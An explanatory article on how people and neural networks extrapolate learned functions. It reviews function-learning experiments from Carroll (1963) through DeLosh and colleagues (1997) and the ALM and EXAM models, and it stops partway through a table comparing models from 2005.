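# How people and neural networks extrapolate learned functions

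## What a function-learning experiment measures

Function learning means learning how a continuous output depends on a continuous input from example pairs. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a driver in a rental car learning how much acceleration a given push on the pedal produces. Psychologists have studied this ability in the laboratory since the early 1960s, mostly with one input and one output. Much of the debate has been about what people predict for inputs well beyond any they have seen. Machine-learning researchers now give the same tasks to neural networks, partly because a network can match every example a person has seen and still extrapolate differently from that person.

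Function learning is most closely related to category learning, in which people sort things into classes. Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues, in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, distinguish the two by the shape of the mapping. Category labels change abruptly at a boundary, while a function's output changes smoothly with its input. Scoring also differs, because an answer in function learning can be wrong but very close, such as predicting that an artery is 78 per cent blocked when the truth is 79 per cent. Researchers therefore average the distance between each prediction and the correct value over trials, which gives the mean absolute error. Some studies instead report a correlation, which is a less strict measure. Someone who always answers y = x when the rule is y = 2x gets a perfect correlation, even though every prediction is half the correct value.

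### One trial

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, ran a version of the task that later work often cites. A student reads that an unknown substance affects arousal in humans and that the task is to learn the relation by trial and error. Three empty horizontal bars appear on a computer screen. The computer fills the top bar, Substance X, to some point on a scale from 0 to 100. The student uses the arrow keys to fill the second bar, Predicted Level of Arousal, on a scale from 0 to 250, then presses the space bar. The third bar then fills to the correct level. The screen also shows the error and a score of 100 minus the error squared, so an error of 3 scores 91 and an error of 10 scores 0.

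The student does 200 of these trials, all with inputs between 30 and 70. After a one-minute break, the student does 45 more, which nobody had mentioned at the start. These trials use new inputs and leave out the third bar, so the student gets no feedback. Fifteen of the inputs lie between 30 and 70, fifteen lie below 30 and fifteen lie above 70.

The training range is 30 to 70, the span of the inputs the learner saw with their correct outputs. Predicting the output for a new input is interpolation if the input is inside this range and extrapolation if it is outside.

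Procedures vary between laboratories. Some experimenters have used numbers in place of bars, and one pair had people respond to the length of a tone with the size of a hand movement. León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018), in *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, ran the task online with 322 people. In their bar version, the width of one bar was the input and the height of another was the answer, and participants could not continue until their answer was within a small margin of the correct one. After 40 such trials, they made 40 extrapolations without feedback. Other participants saw the same data as points on a plot. For some of them the points stayed on the screen, so they did not have to remember the data.

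The training range has clear ends when there is one input, but with many inputs, one common definition replaces the range with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training examples. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, found that the test images in several standard collections all fall outside the hull of the training images, so by this definition an image classifier extrapolates nearly all the time. This is a good reason to study extrapolation with one input, where the word keeps its ordinary meaning.

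### Why the examples cannot settle the answer

Suppose a learner has seen three pairs: 1 goes with 2, 2 goes with 4, and 3 goes with 6. The line y = 2x passes through all of them. So does every curve of the form

y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3),

because the added term is zero at x = 1, 2 and 3 whatever the number c is. There is one such curve for each value of c, so infinitely many curves fit the data with no error at all. Now ask for the output at x = 6. The added term there equals 60c. Setting c = 0 gives 12, c = 1 gives 72 and c = −0.2 gives 0. To reach any other value v, set c = (v − 12)/60. The three examples therefore permit every possible answer at 6. A fourth example would not change this, since it only puts one more factor into the product.

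People do not experience the problem this way. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*, use the sequence 9, 15, 21, where the next number could be 27 or 149.5 under rules that fit equally well, and where the reader is surely leaning towards 27. (A cubic of the kind above, with c at about 20.4, produces the 149.5.)

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well. *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* (2022) gives much the same definition and notes that nobody has defined the term rigorously beyond that. Every learner needs an inductive bias, but no bias helps on every problem. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) summarises the no-free-lunch theorem as ruling out a completely general-purpose learner, since any learning procedure generalises better on some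 problems and worse on others.

In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths uses a small simulation to show the trade-off between bias and variance. Griffiths fitted a straight line, a quadratic and an eighth-degree polynomial to noisy points generated from a quadratic curve. The polynomial came closest to the points but predicted new ones less well than the quadratic, because it had also fitted the noise. Over 100 fresh samples of ten points each, the line varied little but was always wrong in the same way, while the polynomial was about right on average but varied widely between samples. With 100 points per sample, the quadratic and the polynomial varied by nearly the same amount.

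So plentiful data can make up for a poor bias only in the range the data cover. Griffiths drew all the inputs from one range. A hundred points between 1 and 3 would closely determine a smooth curve there but leave the output at 6 as uncertain as before.

### Why extrapolation shows more than interpolation

With c = 1, the cubic curve differs from the line by less than 0.4 everywhere between x = 1 and x = 3, but by 60 at x = 6. A participant who answers in whole numbers could hardly show a preference for either one inside the training range, however strong that preference was. A single answer at x = 6 would reveal it.

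Interpolation depends on inductive bias too. The curve y = 2x + A sin(πx) also passes through all three points and returns to the line at x = 6, but between the points it can swing as far from the line as one likes, depending on A. People and the usual models both tend toward smooth curves, however, so their predictions between the points are nearly the same, which leaves little for an experiment to detect.

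In the 1997 experiment, the average error was 2.4 units on the 250-unit scale by the end of training and 3.2 on new inputs inside the training range, so people interpolated almost as well as they remembered. DeLosh and colleagues add that some participants extrapolated very differently from others, which training and interpolation answers alone would not have shown. Lucas and colleagues point out that quite different models can produce similar patterns of interpolation error, whereas the learner's prior beliefs have relatively more influence on judgments far from the data. That is why Wilson and colleagues asked their participants to extrapolate.

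A person's extrapolations can reflect forgetting as well as bias. Someone who has seen 200 bars may have forgotten most of them, so some of what looks like a preference for one curve could be a gap in memory.

### What a neural network is

In these experiments, a neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. The input passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total (for instance, replacing negative totals with zero) and passes the result on. The last layer gives the output.

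Training means finding weights that reproduce the examples. In gradient descent, the computer measures the average squared gap between the network's outputs and the correct ones, works out which way to change each weight to shrink that gap, changes all the weights a little, and repeats. The smallest possible case has one weight, w, and computes y = wx. If w starts at 0 and each step moves it by 0.05 times the slope of the error on the three pairs above, w goes to 0.93, 1.43, and 1.70, and continues toward 2.

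That tiny network can only represent straight lines through zero, so it must output 12 at x = 6. Its inductive bias is plain from its formula. The bias of a network with thousands of weights is harder to see, because a great many settings of the weights reproduce the three pairs exactly and gradient descent stops at one of them. Which one depends on how the units connect, the random initial weights and how the training ran. The trained network therefore continues the data in one particular way, called its default extrapolation, even though nobody specified a preference among curves.

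### Whose continuation is the intended one?

Suppose a person and a network both fit the three pairs perfectly, but at x = 6 the person answers 12 and the network answers 7. The pairs are as consistent with 7 as with 12, so they don't show that the network is wrong.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe the same difficulty with pictures in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, whereas people classify by shape. Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position. They write that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations about it. They also warn that the human rule is not always the goal, since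 in medicine, for example, one may want a system that improves on human judgment.

So "intended" needs a standard from outside the examples. Researchers have used three, often without remarking on the choice: the true function, the average human answer, and the spread of human answers. An invented case helps to keep them apart. The experimenter's hidden rule is y = 2x. Ten people see the three pairs, and at x = 6 six of them answer 12 while four answer 6, the largest output they were ever shown. (People do this. A couple of the 1997 participants gave old answers to new inputs in just this way.)

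**The true function** is the rule the experimenter used to generate the data. Here it gives 12, so the network that answered 7 is off by 5. This is the usual standard in machine learning. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, measures the error of language models on functions drawn at random from known families. The standard is cheap to use because it needs no human participants. But no learner can see the hidden rule. Had the experimenter used the cubic with c = 1, the true answer would be 72, and all ten people would be badly wrong despite making a sensible guess. The 2026 study deals with part of this problem by including a reference learner, a statistical method that already assumes the right family of functions. The error of that method shows roughly how much any learner could learn from the examples.

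**The average human answer** is 9.6 in the invented case. Segert and Cohen (2023), in *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning*, ask whether the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, can reproduce human extrapolation. A study can also train a network against one standard and test it against another. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, trained a network only on correct outputs and then scored it by its distance from people's answers.

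Older studies often compare a model's errors with human errors to test whether the same functions are hard for both. This can be misleading because each error is only a distance from the true function. If the true value is 12, a person who answers 9 and a model that answers 15 are both off by 3, so they count as agreeing even though their answers fall on opposite sides of the true value.

Averages can also mislead. None of the ten people gave the average answer, 9.6, so a network that gave it would match the average perfectly while behaving like none of them. Wilson and colleagues object to averaging because it erases structure visible in each person's own curve.

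Matching **the spread of human answers** means reproducing the split between the six people who answered 12 and the four who answered 6. A learner has to give probabilities for its answers, and its usual score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's answer. A learner that puts 0.6 on 12 and 0.4 on 6 scores about −0.67, the best possible score here. One that puts 0.9 on 12 and 0.1 on 6 scores about −0.98, and one that is certain of 12 scores minus infinity, because it gave zero probability to the answer four people chose. The score depends only on answers, so a network could match the spread through a process no human mind uses. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, regard that as good enough for people and machines working together.

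The spread in people's extrapolations also affects whether a pattern has an "intended" continuation. If nearly everyone continues it the same way, a network that continues it differently can fairly be called wrong. But if people split six to four, there may be no single intended continuation, and scoring the network against one curve would penalize it for giving the same answer as a large minority. Real disagreement is hard to tell from carelessness. León Villagrá and colleagues plotted every participant's extrapolations, and the lines spread widely in some conditions. Participants earned 40 cents for about eight minutes' work, so carelessness probably explains some of that spread.

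## 1963 to 1997: which functions people learn easily and how they extrapolate them

Carroll (1963), in *Functional Learning*, argued that people who learn pairs of magnitudes fit a curve to them rather than simply storing the pairs. In the experiment, participants saw a V-shaped mark somewhere along a narrow rectangle and responded by putting a vertical mark on a line below it. They studied 15 of the V's 26 possible positions and then responded to all 26, so they had to interpolate and extrapolate. In three conditions, a simple function linked the positions of the two marks. The function was a straight line in two of these conditions and a quadratic, a curve with a single turn, in the third. In three other conditions, Carroll paired the positions at random.

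People learned the functions much better than the random pairings. Busemeyer and colleagues report average errors of 0.03 for a line against 0.94 for an erratic pairing of the same marks, and 0.58 against 1.29 for the quadratic. People who studied random pairs still tended to give answers that changed smoothly from one input to the next. According to Carroll's abstract, reprinted in Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999), four simple polynomial terms covered most of the reliable variation in the average answers. If people had memorised some pairs as well as learning a curve, the remaining variation should have leaned towards the correct pairs, but it did not. Averaging smooths the answers, so this is weaker evidence about any one person.

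### The order of difficulty

After Carroll, most researchers compared how fast people learn different functions. If people learn one function sooner than another from equally good examples, they probably expected it more, so speed of learning is a rough measure of inductive bias. Lucas and colleagues note that the order of difficulty agrees with the results of Brehmer's 1974 study, in which people judged how probable various kinds of relation are.

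**People learn rising relations more easily than falling ones.** Björkman (1965) had twelve-year-olds match one drawn line to another. Those who learned a rising relation did better on the trained lengths and on new lengths inside and outside the training range. Naylor and Clark (1968) gave each of nine groups of ten students a noisy relation, with correlations ranging from −0.8 to +0.8. Students' answers followed the input more closely than the true outcomes did when the relation was positive, and less closely when it was negative. Naylor and Clark attributed this to a habit of taking "related" to mean "positively related".

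Eisler and Spolander (1970), by contrast, taught 21 sixth graders, seven to a group, and found about the same performance for rising and falling lines. They kept the total squared difference between inputs and outputs equal across the groups. This matters when both quantities are lengths, because a child who simply copies the input may land closer to the right answer on a rising line than on a falling one. Copying could therefore explain some of the advantage for rising lines that Björkman found, but not Brehmer's 1971 result, because Brehmer's participants saw lines and answered with numbers, so they had nothing to copy. They still did best with a rising line, next best with a falling line, and worst with U-shaped and upside-down U-shaped rules.

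The main disadvantage of falling lines seems to be that people learn them more slowly. In a 1973 study by Brehmer, 96 high-school students learned positive relations faster than negative ones, but their final performance depended only on how closely input and output were correlated.

People learn lines more easily than curves, and they also seem to start from a line when the rule is a curve. De Klerk and Oppe (1972; abstract reprinted in Holzworth) taught 16 people either a linear or a quadratic rule. Those who learned the quadratic rule improved the linear part of their answers first and the curved part only later. Busemeyer and colleagues describe the same pattern for S-shaped curves, in which early answers correlate best with a line, but their correlation with the true curve grows until it is the stronger of the two.

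Byun, in *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a thesis from 1995, compared a line with several curves that also rise all the way. Lucas and colleagues list the errors from that thesis and from the 1997 experiment by DeLosh and colleagues:

| Experiment | Average human error, smallest first |
|---|---|
| Byun, 1A | line 0.15; accelerating power curve 0.20; decelerating power curve 0.23; logarithm 0.30; S-shaped logistic 0.39 |
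| Byun, 1B | line 0.20; square root 0.35 |
| Byun, 2 | line 0.18; quadratic 0.28; cyclic 0.68 |
| DeLosh and colleagues, 1 | line 0.10; exponential 0.15; quadratic 0.24 |

Part of every number is clumsiness in producing the answer, which would be there even if the person knew the function perfectly. The error on the line alone runs from 0.10 to 0.20 across experiments, so the figures are safest to compare within a row. (Busemeyer and colleagues rank the two power curves the other way round, and a gap of 0.03 is not much to argue over.)

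**Curves that only rise or only fall are easier to learn than curves that change direction, and cyclic functions are hardest.** In the bottom row, the error is 0.15 for the exponential and 0.24 for the quadratic, which fits the first claim. But the logistic curve, which never changes direction, has an error of 0.39, while the quadratic in Byun's other experiment has 0.28. The error on the line was similar in those two experiments, so the logistic was probably harder. How sharply a curve bends seems to matter too. Byun's participants flattened the bends, answering too low where a curve bulged upwards and too high where it bulged downwards.

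Busemeyer and colleagues could cite only one experiment comparing cyclic functions, which go up and down repeatedly, with a quadratic. The gap in that experiment was very large, 0.68 against 0.28, and they considered the result reliable. People can still learn cyclic functions, and seeing the inputs in increasing order helps. The same ordering helps with quadratics but makes no difference for rising lines, presumably because people need no help with those.

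### A possible exception

Koh and Meyer (1989), in *Induction of Continuous Stimulus-Response Relations*, found that people learned a curve more easily than a straight line. Six students at the University of Michigan saw two vertical bars on a screen, between 2.5 and 75 millimetres apart, and were asked to press a key twice so that the time between presses matched the distance. They practised for five sessions of 60 blocks. Each block contained 12 distances, eight with feedback and four without.

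In the first experiment, the correct interval was a power function of the distance with an exponent of about one third, so it rose steeply at first and then more slowly. The students came close to this function within one session, and they did as well on the four distances without feedback as on the other eight. The next experiment used a logarithmic rule. Early in training, people's intervals were too short at middle distances and too long at the shortest and longest ones, as they would be if people were trying to fit a power function. In the last experiment, the rule was a straight line, 453.5 milliseconds plus 10.9 for each millimetre, and the early errors went the other way. Both biases shrank over the five sessions.

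The students did better with a curve than with a line here, the reverse of the usual order. Whether this is a real exception depends on the scale. A power function becomes a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, and Busemeyer and colleagues point out that on those scales the usual advantage of lines returns. The line in the last experiment was awkward for someone expecting a power function because it started at 453.5 milliseconds, not because it was straight. A line through zero is itself a power function, with an exponent of 1. Lucas and colleagues cite the fuller 1991 report of this work as only a possible counterexample, which seems about right. The four distances without feedback all lay in the middle of the range, so the experiments don't show how these students would have extrapolated.

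### Extrapolation in the 1997 experiment

DeLosh and colleagues could find only three earlier function-learning studies that tested extrapolation: Carroll's, one mentioned in passing in a book chapter, and one from 1975 in which people forecast pollution levels. For their own experiment with the bars for Substance X and arousal, they recruited 108 Purdue University undergraduates and randomly assigned 12 to each of nine groups.

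The groups differed in the function and in how many different inputs made up the 200 training trials. Some saw 8 inputs 25 times each, some saw 20 inputs 10 times each, and some saw 50 inputs 4 times each. The functions were:

- a line, y = 2.2x + 30, which gives outputs from 96 to 184 in the training range and from 30 to 250 over the whole scale;
- an exponential curve that climbs ever more slowly towards 200;
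- a quadratic, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, which is a hump with its peak at 50.

The quadratic is the hardest test of extrapolation. Inside the training range, it falls only from 210 at the peak to 177 at the edges, on a response scale that runs to 250. At inputs of 0 and 100, it is about 2.

At the start of training, errors were smallest for the line, larger for the exponential and largest for the quadratic, the same order as before. Errors for all three then converged on the average of 2.4 units given earlier. People did almost as well on new inputs inside the training range, and their tendency to answer too high or too low did not differ between the three functions.

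Outside the training range, people on average gave outputs far beyond any they had learned, and in the right direction, but their errors were consistent. On both sides of the range, they underestimated the linear function and overestimated the exponential and quadratic functions.

Two of these three errors are what straight-line extrapolation would produce. The exponential and the quadratic both bend downwards, so a straight line continued from the edge of the training range lies above them. The quadratic has an output of 177 and a slope of −3.3 at an input of 70, so a straight line continued from there reaches about 77 at an input of 100, where the true output is about 2. The students who extrapolated on both sides gave average answers of 63 at the low extreme and 81 at the high extreme, which are near the straight-line values and far above the true curve.

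The results for the line don't fit this account. The straight continuation of a line is the same line, but people's answers fell below it at both ends, even though they had learned it accurately inside the training range. Their average answers over the whole scale formed a bent curve. The apparatus may partly explain the low answers at the top. The correct answer for an input of 100 was 250, the end of the bar, so people could only miss by answering too low. At the bottom, the correct answer was never below 30, so they had room to miss in either direction. DeLosh later found the same underestimation with a falling line.

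This doesn't fit well with the idea that people work out the rule and then apply it, because someone who had worked out y = 2.2x + 30 would have been about as accurate at 90 as at 50. DeLosh and colleagues then fitted several models to the last 50 training trials and used each one to predict the extrapolations. Most of the models got this kind of detail wrong.

### How many examples, and how much people differ

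The number of different inputs made no reliable difference to learning or extrapolation. DeLosh and colleagues had some reason to expect one. If people learn a function as a list of separate associations, 50 pairs should take longer to learn than 8, just as a long list of words takes longer than a short one. They also thought that people with only a few pairs might memorise them and be unable to extrapolate, while people with many might look for a rule.

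Their explanation, offered after the fact, is that two effects cancelled. People with 8 inputs saw each one more often, and people with 50 saw inputs so close together that learning one helped with its neighbours. An extra analysis of the six most accurate students in each group found a difference only for the line, where errors were 1.9 with 8 inputs, 3.1 with 20 and 5.2 with 50. I would not conclude much from this, because each group had only six people, picked for being accurate.

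The differences between people were much larger. For the line and the exponential, every student extrapolated in the same direction as the group average. For the quadratic, DeLosh and colleagues sorted the 36 students by comparing their most extreme answers on each side with the output at the edge of the training range:

- 29 extrapolated on both sides, and some of them followed the true hump very closely;
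- 5 extrapolated on the low side but not on the high side;
- 2 extrapolated on neither side, and repeated outputs from training in flat runs.

A student counted as extrapolating only if their answers went outside the learned range by at least 3 times the spread of their own interpolation errors. Every student who met this criterion did so by a factor of more than 10, so there were no borderline cases. The averages of 63 and 81 exclude the seven exceptions, so those students do not explain the overestimation.

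These students' answers show how much the judgment of a network depends on the standard used. Suppose a network trained on the same 200 examples continued the hump exactly and answered 2 for an input of 100. It would match the true function perfectly and agree well with a few students, but it would be about 80 units away from the average student who extrapolated. A network that answered 180 would be far from both the true function and that average, but it would stay within the learned outputs, as seven of the 36 people did on that side.

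### The second experiment

DeLosh and colleagues ran a second experiment to check that the result did not depend on the instructions or on the story about arousal, since people might already believe that arousal rises and then falls with the dose of a drug. The 24 participants, Purdue students paid 4 to 7 dollars depending on their accuracy, learned how the amount of a plant hormone relates to the height of a plant. The instructions were only to learn each pair as it came up, with no mention that the pairs were related. The function was the same hump shifted up by 20 units, and training was much shorter, with 20 inputs shown three times each.

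After those 60 trials the average error was 4.95, compared with 4.79 at the same point in the first experiment. The extrapolations were also nearly identical. People again went well beyond the outputs they had learned and overestimated the hump on both sides by a similar amount. So people extrapolate even when nobody has told them there is a relation to find.

The second experiment is less informative about the effect of the story because it used only the quadratic and replaced one unfamiliar substance with another, about which students probably had equally vague expectations. For stories that call up definite expectations, Byun found that people tended to fall back on those expectations when they extrapolated, even after learning the training function very well.

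## 1997: rules, associations and a model that combines them

Psychologists had two explanations of how people learn a function. People either work out a formula and apply it to new inputs, or link each input to its output and treat a new input like the old ones it resembles. Carroll had already described the extreme form of each. Someone who has the exact formula answers as well outside the training range as inside it, while someone who only stores pairs gives the output of the most similar stored input and so never goes beyond the outputs already seen. Two of the students who learned the hump in the 1997 experiment roughly followed the second pattern, but most students fitted neither.

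DeLosh and colleagues therefore built models of both kinds. For each function, they looked for the simplest settings that brought a model within 1.2 units of the students' average answers at the end of training. They kept those settings for the test, so the fit used no extrapolation data. All the models came within the limit, with errors of 0.75 to 1.14 units, but they gave very different answers outside the training range.

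### Models that learn a formula

The polynomial hypothesis-testing model, which Carroll outlined and Brehmer developed in 1974, gives the learner a rule of the form

y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x² + … + bₚxᵖ.

Learning means finding the coefficients. Brehmer supposed that people try a straight line first, then a quadratic, then a cubic. This agrees with the finding that people's early answers look like a straight line even when the function is curved. But Busemeyer and colleagues point out that Brehmer never specified how a person rejects a hypothesis or chooses the coefficients to test.

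DeLosh and colleagues filled the gap with an algorithm from engineering. After each trial, it adjusts all the coefficients in proportion to the error, correcting for the fact that x, x² and x³ rise together but differ greatly in size (at x = 70, x³ is 343,000). This makes learning gradual, so the model they tested differs somewhat from Brehmer's. In *Discontinuities in function learning*, Anderson and Seow contrast his theory, in which the learner must first discover a suitable rule, with the gradual learning that most later models assume.

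The polynomial model failed to match the students because it extrapolated too accurately. A first-degree polynomial was enough for the line and a second-degree one for the quadratic, and both followed the true function almost exactly to the ends of the scale. The students' answers fell below the line on both sides and stayed far above the quadratic. The exponential needed a cubic, which came out too high at the upper end, as the students did, but matched the true curve at the lower end, where the students were also too high. DeLosh and colleagues tried every degree from 1 to 10, and none produced the students' pattern.

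Koh and Meyer had proposed a different rule model in 1991, the log-polynomial adaptive-regression model. It applies the polynomial to logarithms:

ln y = b₀ + b₁ ln x + b₂(ln x)² + …

The reasoning is that people's impressions of a length or a duration don't grow in proportion to the physical quantity, so a learner presumably fits a rule to the impressions. With only the first two terms, the formula is a power function, y = e^(b₀) · x^(b₁), which is what Koh and Meyer's students seemed to expect at the start of training. The model also penalises curvature, but the penalty matters only while there are few examples, so the learner starts with a simple function and adds curvature as it sees more of them.

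On logarithmic scales the line y = 2.2x + 30 is a curve, because of the 30, and the model needed a fifth-degree polynomial to fit it. Of the other two functions, one needed degree 2 and the other degree 8, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which. Unlike the plain polynomial, this model makes errors outside the training range, but they don't match people's. It was too high on the line at the upper end and too low on the hump at the lower end, and people erred in the opposite direction in both places.

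Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, object to the general form of this argument. They say that accurate extrapolation requires a learned rule, but that a person can learn the rule and still extrapolate inaccurately. The objection is fair, but slips in applying a known line would not have lowered the students' average at the lower end of the scale.

### ALM, a network that links inputs to outputs

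The Associative Learning Model (ALM) is a small neural network that stores no formula. It was adapted from ALCOVE, Kruschke's 1992 model of category learning, so that one theory could cover both category learning and function learning. The 1997 version has 201 input nodes, one for each half-unit from 0 to 100, and 251 output nodes, one for each whole number from 0 to 250. A weight wⱼᵢ connects every input node i to every output node j. One trial has four steps.

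1. The input x activates each input node according to how close the node's value Xᵢ is to x: aᵢ(x) = exp(−γ(x − Xᵢ)²). A large γ means that only very near nodes respond.
2. Each output node adds up the activations it receives, multiplied by the weights: Oⱼ(x) = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ aᵢ(x).
3. The chance of answering Yⱼ is that node's share of the total, Oⱼ / ΣₖOₖ. The average answer, m(x), is therefore a weighted average of the output values.
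4. The correct output z activates the output nodes in the same bell-shaped way, fⱼ(z) = exp(−γ(z − Yⱼ)²). Each weight then changes in proportion to the error: wⱼᵢ increases by α(fⱼ(z) − Oⱼ(x))aᵢ(x), where α is the learning rate.

For the line, the fitted values were γ = 2 and α = 0.8. If all the weights are zero and the first training input is 41, with a correct output of 120, the weight from input node 41 to output node 120 goes up by 0.8. The weight from input node 41.5 to the same output goes up by 0.49, because that node is 61 per cent active. Input node 43 is hardly active, so its weights barely change.

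What the network learns about one input therefore spills over to its neighbours. This spillover can explain why people learn a function faster than a random pairing, which Carroll had argued associations could not do. Busemeyer and colleagues trained ALM on Carroll's materials and got an average error of 0.03 for the line against 0.21 for the random pairing of the same marks. The difference vanished when they made the spillover too narrow, so Carroll's argument holds only for a model without spillover. The network also learned a quadratic better when the inputs came in increasing order, with an error of 0.031 against 0.044. Researchers had until then taken that effect in people as a sign of hypothesis testing.

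Some other results depended on what the network had learned beforehand. With no earlier training, ALM learns rising and falling lines equally fast, but people don't. Busemeyer and colleagues fixed this by teaching the network y = x before the experiment began. For Byun's five rising functions, that starting point gave the wrong order of difficulty, so they replaced it with a line running from the smallest input and output to the largest, which gave the right order. Because they made this change after seeing the first version fail, the result is weaker evidence than the simulations that worked the first time. It does show that the network's inductive bias lies partly in the width of the spillover and partly in the starting weights.

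They also said they had not used a more powerful network with a middle layer of nonlinear units because it might need several thousand trials to learn a simple line, whereas people need far fewer than a hundred.

### Why ALM's answers go flat

Suppose ALM has learned the hump from inputs between 30 and 70, starting from zero weights, and then gets an input of 80. The most active input nodes are those around 80, which the training inputs barely activated, so their weights are still close to zero. The network's answer must come from the small overlap between the activation around 80 and the activation that training inputs produced.

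Multiplying the two bell curves and adding over all the nodes gives the size of that overlap. The strength of a training input T's influence on the answer at x is roughly proportional to exp(−γ(x − T)²/2). With γ = 3, the fitted value for the hump, the training input 70 has a strength of about exp(−150) at x = 80, and the training input 68.5 has about exp(−198). Both are tiny, but the first is about 10²¹ times larger. Step 3 keeps only relative sizes, so the network gives the same answer as for an input of 70, about 177. The same happens at 90 and at 99, so the answers form a flat line from the edge of the training range onwards, while the true curve drops to about 10.

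A smaller γ spreads the influence more widely and lets the answers move a little beyond the learned outputs. DeLosh and colleagues tried values from 0.003 to 3, and none gave substantial extrapolation. They plotted ALM with γ = 0.03, which spreads the influence so widely that the model no longer fitted the training data well enough, and its answers still fell far short of the students'.

If the network has prior training, its answers outside the new training range drift back towards what it learned first instead. In a simulation by Busemeyer and colleagues, ALM began with y = x and then learned a steeper line in the middle of the scale. Its answers returned towards y = x at both ends.

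Comparisons of human and neural network extrapolation go back at least to this work. The network fitted the training answers about as closely as the other models did, but its default extrapolation was flat, while most people continued the trend.

### EXAM's added rule

The Extrapolation-Association Model (EXAM) learns in the same way as ALM but produces answers differently. DeLosh and colleagues took the idea from the 1975 study of pollution forecasts, in which people extrapolated exponential growth in nearly a straight line.

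In the 1997 version of EXAM, the input nodes are only the inputs that appeared in training. For a new input x, the model picks one of these stored inputs, Xᵢ, with a probability equal to that node's share of the total activation, which in practice means the nearest one. It then looks up what ALM would answer there and at the stored inputs on either side, and responds with

y = m(Xᵢ) + [m(Xᵢ₊₁) − m(Xᵢ₋₁)] / (Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₁) · (x − Xᵢ).

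The first term is the remembered answer, and the second is the local slope multiplied by the distance from the remembered point. The highest stored input has no neighbour above it, so the model uses the slope between the last two points there.

In a simplified case with the hump, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, the last two stored inputs are 65 and 70, with outputs 191.3 and 176.7. The slope between them is −14.6/5, or about −2.9. At an input of 100, 30 units further on, the model's output is 176.7 − 30 × 2.9, or about 89. The true value is 1.7.

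The highest input in the actual test was 99, where the true value is 9.9. The three groups of students had seen different inputs near the edge, so the straight line differs a little between them. If the model has learned the outputs exactly, it gives:

| Inputs seen in training | Last two inputs | Straight-line answer at 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 and 69.5 | 96 |
| 20 | 68.5 and 70 | 84 |
| 50 | 69.5 and 70 | 81 |

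The students' average of 81 at the high extreme is at the bottom of this range. It excludes two students who extrapolated on neither side, and including them raises it to 89.

EXAM fits the students' answers less well at low inputs. The hump and all three sets of training inputs are symmetric about 50, so EXAM should give about the same answer at an input of 1 as at 99. The students' average at 1 was 63, or 72 with the two non-extrapolators included, 17 or 18 units lower than at 99. DeLosh and colleagues also report that EXAM did worst on the lower end of the line, where people again answered low. One possible reason is a pull towards zero. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kwantes and Neal in which people's extrapolations tended towards rising functions that pass through the origin, and EXAM has no such bias.

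EXAM can produce the underestimation of the line through a subtle difference in learning speed. Inputs in the middle of the training range get spillover from both sides, but inputs at the edges get it from only one, so the model learns the edges more slowly. Its answers start at zero and climb towards the correct values, so those at the edges lag and are slightly too low. This makes the slope too shallow at the upper edge and too steep at the lower edge, and both errors put the extrapolations below the true line.

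But the lag appears only if the learning rate is low and the spillover wide. When DeLosh and colleagues used the same settings for all three functions, γ = 3 and α = 0.9, EXAM still overestimated the exponential and the quadratic, as people did, but it continued the line perfectly straight. The match for the line therefore depends on their rule of choosing the smallest settings that fitted the training data well enough. The match for the two curves depends much less on the settings, because it needs only a straight continuation.

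EXAM does not store a formula for the whole function. It computes a slope when a question requires one, so a person who learned this way would have no rule to report but could still extrapolate a line accurately.

DeLosh and colleagues suggest that students differ in how often they apply the slope part of the rule. Someone who always applies it extrapolates in a straight line, and someone who seldom does stays near the learned outputs. DeLosh and colleagues did not fit this version of the model to individuals. It would also leave out the students who followed the hump closely, because no mixture of flat answers and straight lines bends down towards 10. Those students' answers look more like the polynomial model's. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes more recent results in which some people tend to learn a rule and others to remember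 examples, consistently across tasks.

### The 2005 comparison

The rule models were at a disadvantage in the 1997 comparison because they did not specify how learning happens from trial to trial. McDaniel and Busemeyer (2005), in *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation*, added a learning mechanism to them and compared the models again on the order of difficulty of the functions, the detailed course of learning, and extrapolation. The results favoured EXAM.

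Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* that the new rule models take in an input as ALM does, but also have a middle layer in which each unit computes one rule, such as a polynomial with given coefficients. The network multiplies each unit's output by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights by gradient descent with a penalty for curvature. The three versions use polynomials, Fourier functions (sums of waves) and S-shaped logistic curves. The models are hybrids because they use explicit rules but learn by association.

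The comparison of learning difficulty covered 13 functions from four experiments. Griffiths et al. and Lucas et al. later calculated how well each model's errors correlated with people's. EXAM has no separate column because it learns the same way as ALM.

| Correlation with human errors | ALM | Polynomial | Fourier | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 functions together | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
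| Rank order of all 13 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Average within each experiment | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

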